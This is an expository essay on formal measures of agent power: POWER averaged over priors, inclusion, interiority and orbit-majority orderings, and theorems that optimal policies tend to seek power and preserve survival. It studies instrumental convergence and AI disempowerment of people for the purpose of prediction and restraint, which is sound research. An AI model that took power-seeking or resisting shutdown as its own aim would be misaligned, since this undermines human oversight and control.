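# Ranking power without choosing one prior over goals

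## Why does a measure of power depend on which goals are counted?

Writers on artificial agents often define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which philosophers call the dispositional view. On this definition, a person with money has more power than a person in handcuffs, because money helps with many goals and handcuffs hinder most. Researchers have two practical reasons to measure power in this sense. The first is to predict what agents will do. If certain situations help with nearly any goal, an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can still guess that it will head for them, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The second is to restrain agents. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proposed penalising an agent for changing its own ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks.

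Either aim requires comparing situations. The usual method is to work out, for each situation, how well the agent could achieve every goal it might have, then average the results across goals. The average is weighted by a probability distribution over goals, called a *prior over goals*. A different prior gives different averages, and sometimes the opposite ranking of situations.

### Agents, positions and goals

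The *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world where actions have uncertain outcomes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, uses it to set out the problem of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

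MIT's course notes *Markov Decision Processes* (2024) illustrate the model with a machine that has three buttons: wash, paint and eject. An object in the machine is dirty, clean, painted or ejected. Washing any object leaves it clean with probability 0.9 and dirty otherwise. Painting a clean object leaves it painted with probability 0.8, clean with probability 0.1 and dirty with probability 0.1. Ejecting the object ends the process. The operator gets 10 points for ejecting a painted object and nothing for ejecting any other, and loses 3 points for each wash or attempt to paint. A *policy* is a rule for which button to press in each state, and the operator wants the policy with the highest expected total points.

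If a process goes on forever, a policy that earns 1 point per step and a policy that earns 2 both have an infinite total, though the second is better. The usual solution is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. One point per step forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 points when γ = 0.9. MIT gives two everyday interpretations of γ. It can reflect people's preference for money today over the same sum next week, or a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step. A small γ makes the agent care mostly about the near future.

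For the study of power, the useful step is to take the reward function out. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call what remains a rewardless MDP. It describes what can happen and is silent on what anybody wants. A *position* is then a state from which the agent sets out, and a *goal* is a reward function that someone adds afterwards, giving each state a number. (In the painting machine the reward depended on the button too; from here on it depends on the state alone.)

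Each policy an agent can follow from a position produces a pattern of discounted visits to states, where a visit t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t. An agent that stays still forever makes 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits to its own state and none to any other. An agent that alternates between states A and B, starting in A, makes 1/(1 − γ²) discounted visits to A and γ/(1 − γ²) to B. The position's *feasible set* is the set of all patterns available from it. A pattern's score for a goal is the sum, over all states, of the discounted visits to each state times that state's reward. The position's *attainable value* for that goal is the highest score in the feasible set. The feasible set doesn't depend on the goal, which is needed only to pick the best pattern from it.

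The same ideas work without discounting. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses finite decision trees, in which an agent passes through choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. A position is the start of such a tree. Each strategy yields a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and the feasible set contains every lottery the agent could bring about. A goal is a utility function over outcomes, and its attainable value is the highest expected utility that any lottery in the feasible set offers.

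Attainable value is an idealisation in both settings because it assumes the agent follows the best policy, whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that although some policy has the reader choose a winning lottery ticket, it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. They also define a variant that uses only the policies the agent knows about. Both versions depend on which goals are counted, so the simpler one is enough here.

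### The POWER formula

Averaging attainable value over a prior gives a first measure of power. Turner and colleagues correct it in two places and write the result in capitals, to keep it apart from the ordinary word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the position, R is a goal drawn from the prior, V*(s, γ) is the attainable value of s for that goal, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over the prior.

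The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't change and which therefore doesn't reflect its control over the future. The factor in front corrects for scale. Discounted visits from any position add up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and attainable values tend to grow with it. Removing the current visit leaves γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining visits into weights that add up to one. POWER is therefore the highest weighted average of future rewards that the agent can achieve for each goal, averaged over goals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

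### Three positions, one prior

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small environment in which each action has only one possible result. From a starting state, the agent can step into a dead end, where it stays forever, or enter a left or right room, neither of which it can leave. Each room has an entrance and, beyond it, a lower and an upper state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of these states forever. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it must return to the lower one at the next step. The comparison is between the dead end, the lower state of the left room, and the lower state of the right room.

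Now suppose that every state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

The dead end offers one future. Its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2.

In the right room, the agent can settle in whichever of the two states has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws falls below x with probability x², so its average is 2/3. The POWER of the lower right state is therefore 2/3 at every discount factor.

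In the left room, the lower state has reward a and the upper state has reward b. Staying in the lower state earns a at every future step. Alternating between the states earns b, then a, then b again, and the discounted weighted average of that sequence is (b + γa)/(1 + γ). Since a equals (a + γa)/(1 + γ), the better of the two plans is worth (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ). On average max(a, b) is 2/3 and a is 1/2, so the POWER of the lower left state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.5 this is about 0.61. It falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, because a more patient agent gives more weight to later steps and can be in the upper state only every other step.

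So for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the right room ranks above the left room, and the left room ranks above the dead end. Most people would give the same ranking without calculating.

### Other priors, other rankings

The ranking depends on the prior as much as on the environment. Suppose an observer is certain that the agent's goal gives reward 1 to the dead end and 0 to every other state. An agent in the dead end achieves this goal completely, while an agent in either room cannot achieve it at all. Turner and colleagues themselves note that under this prior the dead end has the most POWER any position could have. An observer certain of a different goal could rank a different position highest.

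| Prior over goals | Dead end | Lower left state | Lower right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 2/3 |
| Reward 1 for the dead end only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward 1 for the lower left state only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 1 for the lower right state only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ranking can flip even when the observer is far from certain of the agent's goal, so the problem is not limited to extreme priors, where we would hardly need a general measure of power. Suppose an observer gives probability w to the dead-end goal and spreads the remaining 1 − w as in the uniform case. Because POWER is an average, the dead end now scores w + (1 − w)/2 and the lower right state scores (1 − w) × 2/3. These are equal at w = 1/7, and the dead end scores higher for any larger w. An observer who sees a one-in-six chance that the agent wants only to be in the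 dead end must therefore rank the dead end above a state that offers a free choice between two resting places.

The measure also depends on whether the rewards of different states are independent. If the agent always values the two states of the right room equally, having both is no better than having one. With uniform rewards, the right room's power then drops to 1/2, the same as the dead end's.

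The way we divide the world into states also affects the ranking. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of states in which the agent can move freely but does nothing of consequence. He uses the example against claims about what most goals favour, but it is also a problem for measures that average over goals. If Dreamland has three states with independent uniform rewards, the agent can choose the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. Dreamland then ranks above the right room, even though it differs little from shutdown. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would value such similar states similarly. That may be true, but the reply replaces independent rewards with another prior.

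An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, comes close to leaving goals out altogether. In a deterministic world it reduces to the logarithm of the number of states (strictly, of sensor readings) that the agent can reach in n steps. It needs no prior over goals, but it does need a choice of n, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the score keeps changing according to whether n is odd or even. It also gives the lower states of the left and right rooms the same score, because the agent can reach two states from each at any n. The score does not reflect that the agent can stay in both of the right-hand states but in only one of the left-hand ones.

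### A number for every position, or a ranking with gaps

One response is to choose a prior and defend it. An argument for the independent uniform prior is that it has maximum entropy among distributions confined to the range from 0 to 1, which roughly means that it builds in the least further information. Another defence might appeal to what we know about how goals arise. Turner and colleagues note that we have some prior information here, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Choosing a prior produces a *scalar index*, a measure that gives each position one number. A recent example is *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which builds an index for human beings from a set of possible goals and a person's capability to attain each.

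The other response is to assert only the rankings that hold under different priors. Tarsney takes a similar approach, treating power as a relation between positions rather than a number. Turner and colleagues do too, counting how many rearrangements of the rewards among the states favour each position. This approach leaves some pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney concludes that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals.

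A *total order* is a ranking that compares every pair. Height gives one, since for any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. Any scalar index does too. (Strictly, an ordering that lets different things tie is a preorder, but the distinction doesn't matter here.) A *partial order* can leave some pairs uncompared, but it must be consistent, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

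For example, one bunch of keys is at least as useful as another if it includes every key on the other. A bunch with the front door, shed and garage keys outranks one with only the front door and shed keys. But a bunch with the front door and shed keys is *incomparable* to one with the front door and garage keys, because neither includes the other. This is different from a tie, which a small improvement to either bunch would break. If the bunch with the shed key gains an attic key, it still doesn't open the garage, so the two remain incomparable.

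The number of positions the cautious response can rank depends on which priors a ranking must hold under. If it must hold under all of them, no two of the dead end, the left room and the right room can be ranked against each other, because the table above shows that each has the most POWER under some prior. The starting state can still be ranked against the dead end. From the starting state, the agent can step straight into the dead end and stay, or do something else if its goal favours that, so the starting state has at least as much POWER as the dead end under every prior.

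## When does one position give more power whatever the goal?

An agent in the starting state can do anything it could do from the dead end, so no prior ranks the starting state lower. More generally, if one position's feasible set contains another's, the best plan in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so an agent with any goal does at least as well from the position with the larger set. This comparison, called *inclusion*, involves no averaging over goals because it holds for each goal separately.

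The converse also holds, though it is less obvious. If one position's attainable value is at least as high as another's for every possible goal, then the first position's feasible set must contain the second's. So a ranking that holds for all goals can't rank any pair of positions that inclusion leaves unranked.

### Three candidates and a triangle

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have applied for a job, and an agent can join one of several hiring committees. The outcome is the person hired. We can draw every lottery over the three outcomes as a point in a triangle. At each corner, one candidate is certain to be hired, and the closer a point is to that corner, the more likely that candidate is to be hired. At the centre, each candidate has a one in three chance. The middle of the edge between Ann and Ben is a coin toss between the two, with no chance for Cal.

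On the strong committee, the agent can raise any one candidate's probability to 80%, leaving the others with 10% each. It can also choose among these three lotteries at random. Its feasible set is therefore the smaller triangle between them, which consists of all the lotteries that give every candidate at least 10%. On the weak committee, the agent can raise any one candidate to 50%, leaving the others with 25% each, so its feasible set is the triangle of lotteries that give every candidate at least 25%. This triangle lies inside the strong committee's, so the strong committee is at least as good for the agent, whoever it wants hired.

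The agent has no influence on a third, fixed committee, which will hire Ann with probability 5%, Ben with 50% and Cal with 45%. Its feasible set is a single point, which lies just outside the strong committee's triangle because Ann's probability is below 10%. A straight line can therefore separate the point from the triangle, such as the line where Ann's probability is 7%. This line corresponds to the goal of keeping Ann out, no matter who else gets the job. An agent with this goal prefers lotteries that give Ann a lower probability, so it attains 0.95 on the fixed committee and at most 0.90 on the strong one.

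The *separating hyperplane theorem* guarantees such a line whenever a point lies outside a closed convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. (With more than three outcomes, the separating line becomes a flat surface of higher dimension.) So if one position offers a lottery that another lacks, some goal has a strictly higher attainable value at the first position. If no goal does, the second position's feasible set contains every lottery the first offers.

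Convexity matters here. Suppose an agent could appoint Ann or appoint Ben but couldn't toss a coin between them. A position offering only the coin toss would then lie outside the agent's feasible set, even though the toss would serve no goal better than the better of the two appointments. Randomised strategies make the feasible set convex, and Tarsney allows them.

The fixed committee also shows that inclusion is a strict test. Inclusion leaves the agent's positions on the fixed and strong committees incomparable, just because the fixed committee treats Ann slightly worse than the agent could arrange on the strong committee. Yet most people would say that an agent with a great deal of influence over an appointment has more power than one with none.

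### What inclusion predicts

Tarsney's simplest formal definition of power is inclusion. He adds a more demanding one, *interiority*, by which one position outranks another if the second's feasible set lies in the interior of the first's, so that every point in the second set has some room around it in all directions within the triangle. The strong committee outranks the weak one in this sense. A position that lets the agent appoint either Ann or Ben outranks one that lets it appoint only Ann by inclusion but not by interiority, because Ann's certain appointment is a corner of the triangle with nothing beyond it.

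He then asks what an agent with unknown goals would choose. His "random agent" draws its utility function from a probability distribution that meets a few conditions, maximises expected utility, and chooses at random when two options are equally good. Under Proposition 1, this agent is at least as likely to choose a position whose feasible set contains the other's as the other position, and strictly more likely if the containing set is larger. It may still choose the smaller set. Given a choice between "Ann or Ben" and "only Ann", the agent picks the first if it prefers Ben, but tosses a coin if it prefers Ann, since both positions then let it have Ann. When the two preferences are equally likely, it picks the larger set with probability 3/4.

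The proof uses the separating line. If the larger set contains an extra lottery, some utility function makes that lottery better than anything in the smaller set by some gap. The lottery stays better if the utility of each outcome changes by less than half the gap, so a whole region of utility functions favors the larger set. Tarsney assumes that every such region has a positive probability. The agent therefore has some chance of strictly preferring the larger set and no chance of strictly preferring the smaller one.

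By Proposition 2, the random agent chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1 if interiority holds. The agent can improve on its favorite lottery in the inner set by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and the resulting lottery is still in the outer set. This fails only for agents that value all outcomes equally, which have probability zero under Tarsney's conditions.

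Neither of these proofs uses his condition that every rearrangement of a utility function is equally likely. Proposition 1 needs only that no region of goals has zero probability, and Proposition 2 needs only that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. So an observer with firm but not absolute opinions about the agent's goals would reach the same conclusions.

The propositions also help predict how much risk an agent would take to get a stronger position. Suppose an agent can join the weak committee for certain, or apply to the strong one with a probability p that its least favourite candidate gets the job outright. An agent that cares only about appointing Ann compares (1 − p) × 0.8 with 0.5, and applies if p is below 37.5%. An agent that cares only about keeping Cal out compares (1 − p) × 0.9 with 0.75, and applies if p is below about 16.7%. Every other goal, apart from complete indifference,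 gives a threshold in this range. So an observer who doesn't know whom the agent favours can still predict that it will take a 15% risk to join the strong committee. Mere inclusion gives no such guarantee, since an agent that wants Ann would accept no risk to add Ben to its options.

The ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which Tarsney calls absolute power, is at the top of the ordering. Its feasible set is the whole triangle, so it contains every other feasible set. If an agent can bring about any outcome with a probability of only 0.99, and we scale utilities from 0 to 1, no other position can be more than 0.01 better for any goal.

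### Survival and free information

Tarsney argues that these relations cover several things, including survival, that other writers have listed as useful for almost any goal. A dead agent has no choices left, so its feasible set contains only one lottery, the one the world produces without it. If the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival outranks death by inclusion. It usually outranks death by interiority too, unless the lottery lies exactly on the boundary of what the living agent can achieve. He admits that this involves "a modicum of idealization", because the world must treat an idle agent exactly as it would treat a dead one. If rivals would spend money guarding against an idle agent, the two lotteries differ, and the living agent may be unable to reproduce the one that follows its death.

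Information is a simpler case. Suppose a traveller faces two roads, one of them blocked, and does not know which. Taking either road, or tossing a coin to choose, gives an even chance of arriving, so the feasible set contains only one lottery. With a free map, the traveller can arrive for certain, fail for certain, or ignore the map and keep the even chance, so the new feasible set contains the old one. Tarsney argues that an agent given free information can always act as it would have without it, whatever it learns, and so keeps every lottery it had before. This result is close to I. J. Good's theorem, published in the 1960s, that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

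He is more tentative about money, energy and computing power. If these make the agent better at pursuing every end, gaining them improves its position as ranked by interiority, but few resources help with every end.

### Are these results trivial?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then more of it is bound to be useful, but only in the sense that cost-free birthday candles are useful, which is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to carry them. His objection applies to power defined relative to an agent's own ends, and inclusion isn't defined that way. Tarsney points out this difference but still addresses the objection because his first two propositions are similarly simple.

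He replies that elementary results can still be informative. These results imply that agents may give things up and take risks for a better position, and they bring survival and information under one principle. The point about risk is strongest for interiority, where we can sometimes calculate a risk that every agent with a real preference would accept, as with the two committees. The mathematics is also less elementary than the charge suggests, because although a larger feasible set is obviously never worse, it isn't obvious that every verdict holding for all goals must come from a larger feasible set.

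The charge is still right that the hard part is showing that real options stand in this relation. Gallow also objects that a longer menu takes more time to think over, and that having more options than other people may cause resentment. In Tarsney's model, drawbacks like these change the lotteries the agent can reach, so the position with more options may no longer contain the other, in which case Proposition 1 is still true but doesn't apply.

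### One ordering, many indices

Inclusion also explains how far different scalar indices can disagree. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) defines power in two layers. The lower layer is inclusion between feasible sets, which here consist of patterns of discounted visits to states together with the actions the agent takes there. Inclusion needs no prior but leaves some pairs of positions unranked. In Oberman's example, a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere may each have an advantage the other lacks.

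The upper layer consists of scalar indices. Oberman allows any index that is *monotone*, meaning that if one position's feasible set contains another's, the first position never scores lower. One example is attainable value averaged over a prior. To rank two positions when neither feasible set contains the other, each index uses some further input, such as a prior or a single utility function.

He claims that all such indices agree on the pairs that inclusion ranks and disagree only on the rest. The agreement follows from the definition of "monotone", but it has to allow for ties. No monotone index reverses a ranking by inclusion, but some score the two positions equally. For example, an index that measures only how well an agent can get Ann appointed gives "Ann or Ben" the same score as "only Ann". The disagreement follows from the separating line. If neither of two feasible sets contains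 the other, one goal favours the first position and another goal favours the second. Attainable value for a single goal is itself a monotone index, so every incomparable pair has two indices that rank it in opposite ways.

Oberman likens this ordering to one the statistician David Blackwell studied in the early 1950s for comparing experiments, or more generally sources of information. One source is at least as informative as another if every decision-maker does at least as well with it, whatever the decision and payoffs. Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when the less informative source is equivalent to a noisy copy of the other. For example, a map that is wrong one time in five lets the traveller arrive with any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The owner of a perfect map can match this by deliberately misreading it one time in five, and so never does worse. In both orderings, one side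 is at least as good as the other for every possible payoff exactly when it can imitate the other. Both orderings also leave many pairs unranked, since two maps may each show something the other lacks.

### Why discounting leaves so little to rank

With discounted rewards on states, no state's feasible set contains that of a different state unless we first remove the reward for the current state. Without that step, inclusion cannot rank any two different states.

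For any two different states s and s′, there is a goal that gives reward 1 for being in s′ and 0 for being anywhere else. An agent already in s′ collects 1 at once, so the attainable value of s′ is at least 1. An agent in s needs at least one step to reach s′, so the attainable value of s is at most γ times that of s′, and γ is less than 1. So s does worse than s′ for this goal, and swapping the two states gives a goal for which s′ does worse than s. The two are therefore incomparable, however many options either has.

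If only the dead end has a reward and γ = 0.9, an agent in the dead end attains 10 and an agent in the starting state attains 9. POWER excludes the reward for the current state, and both positions score 1 for this goal. Because of this tie, the starting state could outrank the dead end under every prior.

Even after the correction, few pairs of states rank the same way for every goal. In a world where each action has a single possible result, state A ranks at least as high as state B for every goal exactly when the agent can step directly from A into every state that it could enter next from B. The agent can then copy any plan it could follow from B, from the next step onwards. If A lacks one of B's next states, the agent does better from B when its goal rewards only that state. In the two-room environment, the lower left state therefore outranks the upper left one, from which the agent can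 only return to the lower. The lower and upper states of the right room lead to the same two next states, so they tie for every goal. But the starting state doesn't outrank the lower left state, even though the agent can walk there, because it has to pass through the entrance first. If the agent's goal is to be in the lower left state, this delay multiplies the value of reaching it by γ.

A patient agent loses little by waiting. At γ = 0.99, one step of delay reduces the value by 1%, which an observer might reasonably ignore. But if a ranking must hold for every goal, even this small loss matters, because for at least one goal nothing compensates for it. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to destroy itself and which can do so immediately. If the agent discounts the future and gets a reward for each step it spends destroyed, surviving first and dying later is worse than dying immediately,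 so survival no longer outranks death for every goal.

Oberman's main theorem about power avoids the difficulty because it compares positions that start in the same state. It concerns a person who follows an AI system's advice in some fraction of their behaviour. The person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the system advises, worked out separately for each utility function. Oberman shows that as the fraction grows, this guarantee never rises for any utility function, provided that the system could recommend anything the person might have done unaided. His lower layer doesn't rank different states against each other, however. A wealthy person who can go anywhere doesn't outrank a poor one who can't, if the model represents their situations as different states, because some utility function rewards only being in the poor person's situation.

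The difficulty also does not arise in Tarsney's decision trees, because utility there depends only on the final outcome. Delay does not lower utility, and the agent gets no reward for where it is on the way. A position therefore contains every later position that the agent can reach by its own choices alone. But if every difference of route makes a different outcome, so that "Ann gets the job after a long dispute" and "Ann gets the job at once" are different outcomes, then two branches of the same choice have no outcome in common and neither can contain the other. Inclusion still ranks a position above the later ones it leads to, but it never ranks the options between which the agent has to choose.

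Thorstad introduces Turner and colleagues' theorems with the natural thought that one state offers more options than another when its set of visit patterns contains the other's. Thorstad then extends this to sets that match after relabelling. Only the extension ever applies when the two states are different.

### How often does inclusion hold?

Even without discounting, containment becomes unlikely as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose that from each position the agent can secure some of n outcomes with certainty, along with any lottery over them, and has no access to the rest. One feasible set then contains another exactly when its list of outcomes does. Now let each outcome appear on each list with probability 1/2, independently. An outcome prevents the first list from containing the second only if it is on the second and not on the first, which has probability 1/4. So the first contains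 the second with probability (3/4)^n. Counting both directions, and subtracting the cases where the lists are identical, gives a probability of

2(3/4)^n − (1/2)^n

that inclusion ranks the pair. For five outcomes this is 44%, and for ten it is 11%. (The formula counts empty lists, from which an agent could do nothing at all. Leaving them out lowers the first figure to 41% and hardly changes the second.)

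This calculation treats the two positions as equals, but we may mostly want to compare positions that differ greatly in power. Suppose the first position secures each outcome with probability 0.9, while the second still does so with probability 0.5. The probability that the second secures a given outcome and the first doesn't is then 0.05, so the first contains the second with probability 0.95^n.

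| Number of outcomes | Equal positions: either contains the other | Unequal positions: the stronger contains the weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 50 | about 0.0001% | 8% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how often real options stand in this relation, because real positions aren't independent lists, and a position often contains the later ones it leads to. But the trend matches Tarsney's assessment that most if not all choices involve trade-offs, and that a real agent will therefore rarely if ever face options that can be ranked by inclusion or interiority. He thinks the two relations may still be useful as approximations, much as economists learn from models of infinitely repeated games, which nobody plays.

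The approximation is poor when a single outcome decides the comparison. An agent that can secure nine of ten outcomes is incomparable to one that can secure only the tenth. To say that the first has more power, we have to ignore which outcomes each agent can secure. Tarsney and Turner and colleagues both do this by allowing outcome labels to be swapped before comparing the feasible sets.

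## How does counting over rearranged goals rank positions?

If we rearrange which outcomes get which values in any goal, few of the rearranged goals will favour a position that secures one outcome over a position that secures nine others. Turner and colleagues use this idea to compare positions. One position ranks at least as high as another if, for every goal, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first position as favour the second. We call this comparison *orbit majority*.

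### Three outcomes, six arrangements

Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and the agent's goal values them at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Position X lets the agent secure only a. Position Y lets it secure either b or c. The values can fall in six ways:

| Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Attainable from X | Attainable from Y | Better position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | X |
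| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | X |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Y |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Y |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Y |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Y |

X is better only when a has the top value, so Y wins by four to two.

A goal's *orbit* is the set of different goals we can make by rearranging its values. The orbit in the table has six members. A goal that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 has an orbit of three, and Y wins two to one. If a goal values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, Y wins one to zero, because it wins when a is valued at 0 and ties with X otherwise. A goal that values all three outcomes equally is the only member of its orbit, and X and Y tie.

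Y therefore never loses the count, whatever values we start with. The verdict doesn't depend on how likely one orbit is compared with another, because it is the same in all of them. (It does give each member of an orbit one vote, and whether that is justified is a separate question.)

### What does "most" mean?

Turner and colleagues state their definition for priors over goals. To rearrange a prior, we change which states get which rewards in every goal it covers, and keep the probabilities as they were. The prior's orbit contains all the different priors we can make this way. Position s then has at least as much POWER as position s′ "for most" priors if

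(number of priors in the orbit that give s more POWER) ≥ (number of priors in the orbit that give s′ more POWER)

and this inequality must hold in the orbit of *every* prior with bounded rewards. It covers single goals too, since being certain of a goal is also a prior.

The two-room environment, for example, has eight states: the starting state, the dead end, and three states in each room. The table compares the dead end with the lower state of the right room.

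| Prior at the outset | Size of orbit | Favour lower right | Favour dead end | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability 1/6 that the agent wants only the dead end, uniform rewards otherwise | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Certainty that the agent wants only the dead end | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

An observer with the prior in the middle row has to rank the dead end higher. Orbit majority shows that if eight observers each had the same suspicion about a different state, seven of them would rank the lower right state higher, but it doesn't show that the first observer is wrong.

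"Most" is also weaker here than in ordinary speech, because the definition ignores ties and accepts an equal split. Of the eight goals that reward a single state, two favour the lower left state, two favour the lower right and four favour neither. Separating the two positions requires a richer goal, such as one that gives reward 1 to one state, 0.8 to another and 0 to the rest. With γ = 0.5, 24 of the 56 arrangements of this goal favour the right, 20 favour the left and 12 are ties. The right gains its lead when the 1 falls on the upper left state and the 0.8 falls in the right room, because collecting 1 at every other step is worse than collecting 0.8 at every step.

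A prior that draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution doesn't change when we rearrange it, so it is the only member of its orbit. A majority verdict therefore can't contradict the ranking by POWER under such a prior. We can quickly refute a proposed majority by finding one such prior under which POWER ranks the pair the other way.

### Copies and the pairing proof

There are infinitely many orbits, so we can't confirm a majority by checking them one at a time. Turner and colleagues look for a symmetry instead. They allow rearrangements, called *involutions*, that swap states in pairs and leave any others in place. One feasible set *contains a copy* of another if some involution turns the second set into a subset of the first.

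From the lower left state, the agent can stay put or alternate between the lower left and upper left states. If we swap lower left with lower right and upper left with upper right, these plans become staying in the lower right state and alternating between the two right-hand states. The agent can do both from the lower right state, and it can also move to the upper right state and stay there. So the feasible set of the lower right state contains a copy of the lower left state's set, although the two sets have no pattern in common.

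A copy guarantees a majority, and the proof is short. Let s be the position with the larger feasible set and s′ the other. Let R be any goal, φR the same goal after the exchange, and V(s, R) the attainable value of s for R. Two inequalities hold:

1. V(s, φR) ≥ V(s′, R). Every plan available from s′ has a counterpart available from s, and the counterpart earns as much under φR as the original earns under R.
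2. V(s, R) ≥ V(s′, φR). This is the first inequality applied to φR, since exchanging the states a second time turns φR back into R.

Now suppose that R favours the smaller position, so that V(s′, R) > V(s, R). Putting the pieces together,

V(s, φR) ≥ V(s′, R) > V(s, R) ≥ V(s′, φR).

So φR favours the larger position. Every goal that favours the smaller position therefore has a partner that favours the larger one, and no two goals share a partner, because reversing the exchange gives back only one goal. In any orbit, then, at least as many goals favour the larger position as favour the smaller one.

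The argument also works for POWER. Averaging over a prior preserves both inequalities, and so does subtracting the reward of the current state. The exchange has to match the two feasible sets at every discount factor, including γ = 0, where a pattern contains only the starting position. The exchange must therefore turn s′ into s, so we subtract the same amount on both sides.

The proof also shows why the definition requires exchanges. If we instead relabelled three states in a circle, a to b, b to c and c to a, the second inequality would need the reverse relabelling, and the chain of inequalities would no longer hold.

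A copy is sufficient but not necessary for a majority. Suppose the strong committee must leave every candidate at least a 10% chance, while the fixed committee always gives Ann 5%, Ben 50% and Cal 45%. However we relabel the candidates, the fixed committee gives one of them a 5% chance, so the strong committee's feasible set contains no copy of it. But if we scale a goal so that the candidates are worth 1, x and 0, the strong committee offers 0.8 + 0.1x. The fixed committee can beat this only if Ann is the agent's least favourite candidate and x is above about 0.86. This happens in at most two of the six arrangements, or one of three when x = 1. The strong committee therefore wins in every orbit except that of complete indifference, where the two tie. The same holds for orbits of priors. Inclusion left this pair unranked, but orbit majority ranks the strong committee higher, as most people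 would expect.

### Theorems for every discount factor

Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues compares the POWER of two positions, s and s′. If the feasible set of s contains a copy of the useful part of the feasible set of s′, then s has at least as much POWER for most priors, at every discount factor γ. The useful part consists of the patterns that are the single best choice for some goal. For example, alternating between the two right-hand states isn't in the useful part of the right room's set, because an agent does at least as well by staying in whichever state it prefers. If s also has a useful pattern outside the copy, then for γ strictly between 0 and 1 there is at least one orbit in which s has the higher POWER under more priors than s′ does. The lower right state meets this condition when compared with the lower left one, because the agent can move to the upper right state and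 stay there.

Proposition 6.9 is about choices between actions. Suppose that the plans that begin by going right contain a copy of the plans that begin by going left. The proposition then draws two conclusions, each with a condition of its own:

- Going right leads to at least as much POWER for most priors, provided the agent can't return to the fork after going left.
- Going right is at least as likely to be optimal for most priors, provided no other action at the fork leads to any of the states that lie beyond left or right.

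The second conclusion predicts behaviour, which a ranking of positions by POWER doesn't do by itself. It applies to the starting state of the two-room environment, where entering the right room tends to be optimal over entering the left. Turner and colleagues also apply the idea to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately.

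However, Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 need as "hard-to-satisfy". The copy has to match the original at every step and for every discount factor. If we add one more state to the corridor leading to the right room, the agent has as many places to settle as before, but it reaches the right room a step later. Every plan that begins by going right now visits at least four different states, including the start, while the plan of going left and settling in the lower state visits only three. No exchange of states can turn the shorter route into one of the longer ones, so Proposition 6.9 no longer applies.

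### Long-run behaviour and Pac-Man

The extra corridor stops mattering if the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, because a finite delay doesn't change that average. The average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. An agent that settles in one state has a share of 1 there, and an agent that alternates between two states has a share of 1/2 in each. Turner and colleagues call these long-run patterns *recurrent state distributions*.

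Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach from the same position. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, then for most priors an agent that maximises average reward is at least as likely to find its best pattern in the larger set as in the smaller. The theorem also requires that the two sets share no states with the other useful long-run patterns available. Otherwise, an exchange that should favour the larger set might make some third option best, and the pairing would fail. Proposition 6.12 gives the matching result for POWER, which requires the copy but not this separation.

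Turner and colleagues expect the theorem to cover many reinforcement learning environments, because these tend to be regular. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run patterns fall into three matching groups, one for each room. But they warn that irregular randomness can break the match, and they leave sets that are only "almost similar" to future work.

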